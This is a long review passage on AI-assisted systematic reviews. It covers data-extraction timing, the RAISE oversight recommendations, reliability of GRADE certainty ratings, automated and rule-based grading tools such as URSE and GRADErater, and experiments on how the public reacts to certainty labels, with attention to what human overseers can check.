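How much time AI saves in data extraction depends on how thoroughly people check its work. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the AI alone took 4.5 minutes per article, the AI with human verification took 64.5 minutes, and the traditional human process took about 240 minutes. Human checking therefore took up nearly all of the 64.5 minutes, so a team under pressure to save more time could only do so by spending less time on checking.

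*Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the plan for a randomised trial with a more demanding comparison. The trial will compare an AI and one human checker with the long-standing method they would replace, in which two reviewers extract the same data to catch each other's mistakes.

### What the review organisations require

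In 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews or set standards for them issued a joint position statement on AI: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. They endorsed RAISE, a set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers and others on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis.

Under the statement, review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and anything the AI produced. They must be able to show that the AI will not weaken the review's methods, and people must oversee its use. They must also report when an AI makes or suggests judgements, which clearly include risk-of-bias ratings and decisions to exclude a study. RAISE also asks developers to be open about how their tools work and how well they perform, because reviewers can't justify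 using a tool without that information.

These duties require oversight but don't specify how well it has to work. One team might have two people make every risk-of-bias rating themselves before seeing the AI's, while another has one person approve a completed form, and both could report "human oversight". The experiments with pre-filled sub-questions suggest that the second team would catch fewer errors, though none of the studies described here compared the two arrangements on RoB 2.

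Cochrane has begun to apply RAISE when choosing tools. In slides published by the National Academies, its staff scored nine AI tools for alignment with the recommendations. Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10, otto-SR 7 and Laser AI 6. Cochrane nonetheless ranked Laser AI among its top two, so it must have weighed other criteria.

The protocol *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* describes a larger test that the tools will go through next. The study will run inside ongoing Cochrane reviews and compare human-only work with the use of AI tools, including both fully automated work and work that people share with the AI. It can add or drop tools as results come in. It covers abstract screening, full-paper screening and data extraction, but not risk of bias.

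## Certainty grades from experts, from AI and in front of the public

A systematic review ends by grading how certain the evidence is on each outcome. A grade is one or two words, so it would be easy to print beside an AI's verdict. It would help an overseer only if trained people mostly give the same evidence the same grade, someone can check an AI's grade, and non-expert readers take notice of it.

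### How far trained raters agree

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, each person gave an overall impression and then worked through GRADE. For the overall impressions, reliability (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the Working Group members, so GRADE's own experts agreed no better than students. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among the students and 0.72 among the Working Group members.

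The figures are for two raters, and they seem to describe the average of two people's ratings. They rise with the number of raters in the way that the usual formula for averages predicts:

reliability of k raters = k · r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. A reliability of 0.66 for two raters implies an r of 0.49, and 0.72 implies 0.56. The formula then gives 0.74 and 0.79 for three raters, and 0.80 and 0.84 for four. Mustafa and colleagues' figures for three and four raters are within 0.01 of these, although their abstract assigns the higher figures to the students and has probably switched the two groups. The relevant reliability when one person approves an AI's grade is therefore about 0.5, compared with below 0.2 for one person's unaided impression.

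Part of the improvement may come from looking at the same outcomes twice, since everyone gave their impression first. Raters also submitted joint ratings in random pairs, but this did not improve reliability.

Agreement was lower when reviewers graded their own reviews. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, applied GRADE to three reviews from their research centre, leaving out publication bias. Two experienced reviewers graded each review independently, with a different pair each time:

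| | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Rotator cuff tears (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | κ = 0.41 | 33% agreement | κ = 0.06 |
| Consistency | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% agreement | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Precision | κ = 0.18 | κ = 0.19 | κ = 0.21 |
| Overall | κ = 0.44 | 58% agreement | κ = 0.18 |

(The percentages are for cases where at least one rater gave every outcome the same rating, which makes κ impossible to calculate or meaningless.)

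Precision was poor in all three reviews. To judge it, raters need to know how large an effect has to be before it matters to patients, and some fields have no accepted figure. Some comparisons also had no pooled result, so raters had no single confidence interval to look at. Directness was hard to judge when raters had to decide whether an outcome mattered in itself or stood in for another. Pain was a main outcome in the hip fracture review, but in the rotator cuff review it was a step towards measuring how well the shoulder worked. Reviewers also disagreed about the lowest grade. Some thought any evidence deserved at least "low", and kept "very low" for cases with no evidence.

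A team could settle many of these points before looking at any results. Hartling and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the thresholds are and which outcomes count as stand-ins.

Later estimates of agreement vary. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* describes the reliability of overall grades in Cochrane reviews as fair to substantial, depending partly on the raters' experience. Citing one earlier study, it lists imprecision and risk of bias as the domains graded most consistently and indirectness as the one that needs most judgement. This is nearly the reverse of Hartling and colleagues' results. The type of review may explain the difference, since precision is easier to judge when there is a pooled result. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, one rater's κ with three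 colleagues was 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00.

### Different grades from the same facts

One reply is that GRADE's open reasoning is valuable even when raters reach different grades. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* accepts that every step requires judgement, but argues that a systematic, transparent method lets other people examine and dispute those judgements.

Reviewers who judge precision may ask whether the pooled trials include as many people as a single well-designed trial would need, a number called the optimal information size. This number depends on the size of the effect that the trial is meant to detect. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency* (2026) describes an analysis of antimalarial drugs in which the sample was too small to detect a 25% reduction in risk but large enough to detect a 30% reduction.

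Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome. With conventional settings (5% significance and 80% power), a trial needs about 1,800 people to detect a 25% reduction and about 1,200 to detect a 30% reduction. If the pooled trials have 1,500 people, a rater who chose 25% would lower the certainty grade by one level and a rater who chose 30% would not. The raters could agree on every fact about the trials, and anyone who read their reasons could see that they differed only in this assumption.

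Newer guidance makes such cases easier to record. Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Core GRADE unpacked* that Core GRADE treats each domain, and the overall certainty, as a continuum. A rater can write that the evidence is of low certainty but close to moderate. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency* places the antimalarial concern at the lower end of "serious". Two raters on either side of a boundary may hold almost the same view, but κ in its basic form counts this as complete disagreement.

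The reply is good for readers who see the reasons behind a grade. But someone who sees only "low" beside a claim gets a grade that another trained person might not have given, and can't see the reasons for it. Developers also have no firm answer key for testing an AI, because a system that matched every published grade would have reproduced each review team's choices, including some that another team could reasonably have made differently.

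### A program that grades Cochrane reviews

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that grades evidence from randomised trials by an adapted version of GRADE. Its developers ran it on 115 Cochrane reviews and compared its grades with those of human evaluators. The grades matched 63.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.44. URSE did much better on some of its inputs than on others:

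| Input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the review's methods | 98% | 0.99 |
| Number of participants, for imprecision | 97% | 0.94 |
| Variation between trials (I²), for inconsistency | 90% | 0.90 |
| Risk of bias | 73% | 0.70 |

If errors in the four inputs were independent, URSE would get all four right 62% of the time (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73), close to its rate of agreement on the final grade. The match may be a coincidence, because a wrong input doesn't always change the grade, and people may combine correct inputs differently. Still, the calculation suggests improving the risk of bias ratings first, because making them perfect would raise the 62% to 86%.

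The program does best on the parts that need the least judgement. Counting participants is only one part of assessing imprecision. The quality of the review's methods isn't one of GRADE's five reasons for rating down, because a careful review can still find very uncertain evidence. None of the four inputs measures indirectness, which matters most when someone applies a trial to a claim it wasn't designed to test.

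The breakdown is more useful to an overseer than the grade. A reviewer who knows these figures can accept the participant count after a glance and spend their time on risk of bias. URSE's developers recommend a similar division of labour and advise against full automation, because GRADE depends on subjective judgement and on understanding how researchers produced the evidence.

Using a language model to rate risk of bias may not solve the problem, because tests of this approach have produced widely varying results. In a test by Huang and colleagues, Claude's overall ratings for the effect of assignment matched the published Cochrane ratings on only 57.5% of trials.

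### Rules that propose a grade for people to confirm

In another approach, people make the harder judgements first and then use rules to combine them. In *Paper 1*, the first of two linked articles, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) used this approach in two living network meta-analyses of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis. A network meta-analysis compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. In a living one, researchers keep adding new trials, so they may have to revise many grades repeatedly.

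For direct comparisons, two reviewers first rated how directly each study addressed the question and settled their differences. Decision rules then combined those ratings with risk-of-bias ratings and measures of how much the trials' results varied. The rules proposed ratings for study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency, and an overall grade. Finally, two raters looked at each proposal alongside a chart of the trials' results and confirmed or changed it.

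The raters changed very little. Of the 374 direct comparisons, 292 had only one study, and for these the raters' final decision always matched the proposal. For the other 82, it matched 99–100% of the time on the individual domains and 96% of the time on the overall grade, so the raters changed about three overall grades.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the comparisons rested on a single study, which can't be inconsistent with itself, and so needed little judgement at that stage. The raters also saw the proposed grade before choosing their own, which may have influenced them. When people labelled conversations with GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted, they agreed with the suggestions far more often than people who saw none. To find out whether the same thing happened here, some raters would have to grade the same comparisons without seeing a proposed grade.

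The second article, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *Paper 2*, gives some evidence that the raters were paying attention. It covers indirect comparisons. Suppose some trials compared drug A with a placebo and others compared drug B with a placebo, but none compared A with B. Reviewers can estimate the difference between A and B from the two sets of trials, but only if the trials are similar in ways that affect the comparison. If A's trials recruited newly diagnosed patients and B's recruited patients whom other drugs had failed, the comparison could mislead. GRADE's term for this problem is intransitivity.

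The rule for intransitivity used the indirectness ratings of the two direct comparisons that contributed most to the estimate. Raters accepted its output except when those two together contributed little, for example less than half, as happened for 38% of the estimates. If the top two contribute 25% and 15%, the rule leaves out the comparisons that supply the other 60%. Kamso and colleagues conclude that this rule needs more work.

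The raters accepted all 1,447 proposed ratings for imprecision, the domain on which Hartling and colleagues' raters had agreed least. Fixing the rules in advance may have removed the main causes of disagreement, or the raters may have accepted borderline proposals that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Written rules help an overseer because someone who knows the rule can predict where it will fail. The raters' objections to the intransitivity ratings all had the same identifiable cause, so the developers can correct it once for every later update.

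### The GRADE Working Group's own tool

The GRADE Working Group has also based its official tool, GRADErater, on written rules. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, list seven principles for its design:

- compliance with current GRADE guidance
- transparency
- human oversight
- decision rules
- ease of use
- understandability
- continuous improvement

The developers used official GRADE sources to write rules for every domain, covering both ordinary and network meta-analyses, and GRADE experts validated the rules. They have put a first version online and are evaluating its rules and interface. After revising it, they will present it to the Working Group for formal approval. They plan to later add generative AI features, versions in other languages and a link to GRADEpro, the software many reviewers already use to record their grades.

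Starting with rules makes the tool easier to oversee. The same inputs always produce the same grade, so a reviewer who doubts the grade can check the inputs and then the rule. If developers later use a language model to supply some of the inputs, reviewers will need to check those separately.

The inputs include many decisions that someone has to make before any grading starts. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, describes work on an AI instrument for Core GRADE and lists what the human reviewer must specify or check. The list includes:

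- the original PICO question
- where the estimate of patients' baseline risk comes from
- the threshold for rating certainty, and the smallest difference that matters to patients if that is the threshold
- whether a result close to zero should count as "little or no effect"
- the statistical model for pooling the trials
- how much of the evidence must come from trials at high risk of bias before the grade goes down
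- which subgroups to examine, and which of them should show the larger effect

Hartling and colleagues' raters had struggled with several of the same decisions. In the mask review, the choice of threshold alone could determine whether the evidence on flu-like illness was of moderate or low certainty. An AI that chose the threshold without showing it could therefore produce a defensible grade for a question the overseer hadn't asked.

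Guyatt wants the AI to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them, but he says this person needs a deep understanding of GRADE, or at least of Core GRADE. Few readers of an AI's claim check would have that understanding. An organisation that publishes AI-written grades would therefore need to have specialists check them first or give ordinary readers a simpler task, such as checking whether a quoted trial studied the treatment in the claim.

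Under the joint position statement from Cochrane and its partner organisations (Flemyng, 2025), review authors should declare judgements made by AI, including ratings of individual GRADE domains and of overall certainty. The statement also covers AI-drafted text that summarises the strength of the evidence, which is much closer to what a public claim checker writes.

### Asking a language model for a grade without the evidence

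Someone could skip all these steps and ask a chatbot how strong the evidence for a claim is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this with 22 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model read a clinical claim, without any studies, and had to rate the evidence as "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low".

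Among the models that gave usable answers, median accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Eight worked examples didn't help (21.8%). The models' grades were also almost unrelated to the correct order, with median correlations of −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them.

A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better, with a median accuracy of about 47%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about the strength of evidence that they don't express. But 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored slightly higher than the classifier. Unlike a constant answer, the classifier did put claims in roughly the right order (median correlation 0.37). However, its signal came largely from the wording of the claims and did not carry over to other topics or grading systems, so it is a poor basis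 for a general claim checker.

The test was also unfair to the models in one respect. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, graded by ranking the trials on an automatic risk-of-bias score and dividing the ranking into bands. No expert could work out such a grade from one sentence. The classifier had more than 14,000 labelled examples to learn from, while the models had at most eight.

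The results therefore don't show that language models are unable to grade evidence they can read. But they are a reason for an overseer to ask which studies a grade refers to. If the AI can't name any, its "moderate certainty" may be based only on the wording of the claim.

### How the public reacts to "low" and "high"

Earlier research on showing grades to the public had mostly compared formats, such as letters versus symbols, or versions of the summary table that lists each outcome's effect and grade. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested how people react to the grade itself.

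They adapted a graphic from the *Lancet* which showed that eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. The original graphic rated the certainty of this evidence as low. In the first experiment, 949 American adults saw a version that rated it either "low" or "high". In the second, with 1,191 people, some saw no rating. Everyone answered questions on a seven-point scale:

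| | "Low" | No rating | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Trust in the information | 4.11 | – | 4.74 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.16 | – | 4.64 |
| Intention to wear it in busy places | 3.47 | – | 3.85 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
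| Intention to wear it in busy places | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Compared with people who saw "high", people who saw "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective. Both differences were significant in both experiments, but the difference in intentions was significant only in the first. Calling the rating "quality of evidence" rather than "certainty of evidence" made no difference to these answers, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand. In the first experiment, people who were better with numbers reacted more strongly to the rating.

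People who saw no rating were about two thirds of the way from the "low" group to the "high" group on both trust and perceived effectiveness. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unrated evidence as if it were of high quality, but the averages support a slightly weaker claim. The no-rating group did not differ significantly from the "high" group, but the data are compatible with a gap in trust of up to 0.4 points. Another explanation the researchers suggest is that people start from a neutral assumption and react more strongly to bad news than to good. On either explanation, a checker that omits the grade when evidence is weak will leave readers trusting that evidence too much.

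The fall in perceived effectiveness is harder to judge. All the versions gave the same figures, and low certainty means the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. Some people may have confused weak evidence with a weak effect. But a reader who suspects that poor studies tend to exaggerate benefits would have good reason to expect less from the eye protection.

The researchers attached opposite ratings to the same evidence, and people's trust moved with the rating. Participants had no way to tell that "high" contradicted the original graphic. The experiments show that people use a grade, but they don't test whether people would notice a wrong one.

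### Plain language and GRADE's wording

A reader can react to a grade without understanding it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials in the United States and Norway that tested understanding. People who don't normally wear glasses read a summary of a trial on whether glasses prevent COVID-19. The summary described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's wording, in plain language, or not at all. The researchers then compared how sure people said they could be with how sure the evidence allowed them to be.

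| Understood the uncertainty correctly | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE's wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that people would correctly judge whether enough was known to be sure (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE's wording was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). The trials show that plain language works better than leaving the uncertainty out, but they don't show that it works better than GRADE's wording, because the two intervals overlap a great deal.

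Even with plain language, 63% of the Americans and 47% of the Norwegians misunderstood how uncertain the evidence was, though all of them had passed attention checks and spent at least three minutes on the survey. Holst and colleagues excluded a quarter of the American participants, mostly or entirely because they failed such checks or wore glasses. Someone scrolling past an AI's note on social media will probably read it less carefully than the remaining participants read the survey.

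Only some of the summaries also gave a confidence interval for the effect. Including one helped some people understand how precise the estimate was, but most still didn't. Between 21% and 36% of people in each group understood the precision with an interval, compared with 0–4% without one.

Neither pair of trials tested whether readers benefit from knowing why a grade is low. The protocol by Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2019), *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public*, comes closer. It describes a trial designed to compare different degrees and types of uncertainty and to test whether several sources of uncertainty have a larger effect together. A similar comparison would help developers of a claim checker decide whether to show readers the reasons for a grade along with the grade itself.

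### A grade on an AI's claim check

No published trial appears to have added a GRADE-style rating to an AI's claim check and measured what people did with it. The trials with lay readers suggest that such a rating would affect how much people trust the check, but an AI's check differs from a health authority's graphic in several ways.

Readers may trust an AI less than a human expert from the start. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave health information an average trust score of 3.82 when it was labeled as coming from AI and 4.04 when it was labeled as coming from human professionals. Judging by the reported effect sizes, that gap is about as large as the gap between "low" and "high" in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, although the studies had different designs. Nobody has tested how source labels and certainty grades combine.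 A reader who already discounts the AI might ignore its grade, or might take "low certainty" as a reason to dismiss the whole check.

Another difference is that claim checks often reject a claim. Schneider and colleagues' graphic supported eye protection, so the rating "low" made people more sceptical of it. If an AI instead concludes that a herbal tea does not lower blood pressure and adds "low certainty", some readers who trust that conclusion less will believe in the tea more. This could be right if the evidence against the tea is weak, but readers may also take the label as support for the claim. When ChatGPT rated two false headlines "unsure", belief in them rose by about nine points. A full sentence such as "Few good studies have tested this, and they don't show a benefit" might prevent the confusion.

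A low grade might also lead people to check the evidence. Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the evidence documents (r = −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But using the documents could instead have lowered trust, because another participant described losing trust after seeing the AI contradict the evidence. Trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the documents, so even if a low grade reduced trust, it might do little to make people read them.

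A wrong grade is the most serious risk. URSE's grades differed from people's in more than a third of cases, and a reader who sees "high" is no better able to detect the mistake than Schneider and colleagues' participants were. Printing the reason beside the grade, as in "moderate, because participants knew whether they had a mask", would at least give an overseer something to check against the trial report.

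A trial to test whether this works would have to include some wrong grades. It could show one group the AI's verdict and evidence, a second group the same material with a grade, and a third the grade with its reasons. The researchers would count how often each group accepted a wrong verdict and how often the second and third groups noticed a wrong grade. To detect a rise from 35% to 45% in the share of wrong verdicts that people catch, each group would need to make about 370 judgements of wrong verdicts, and more if each person made several.
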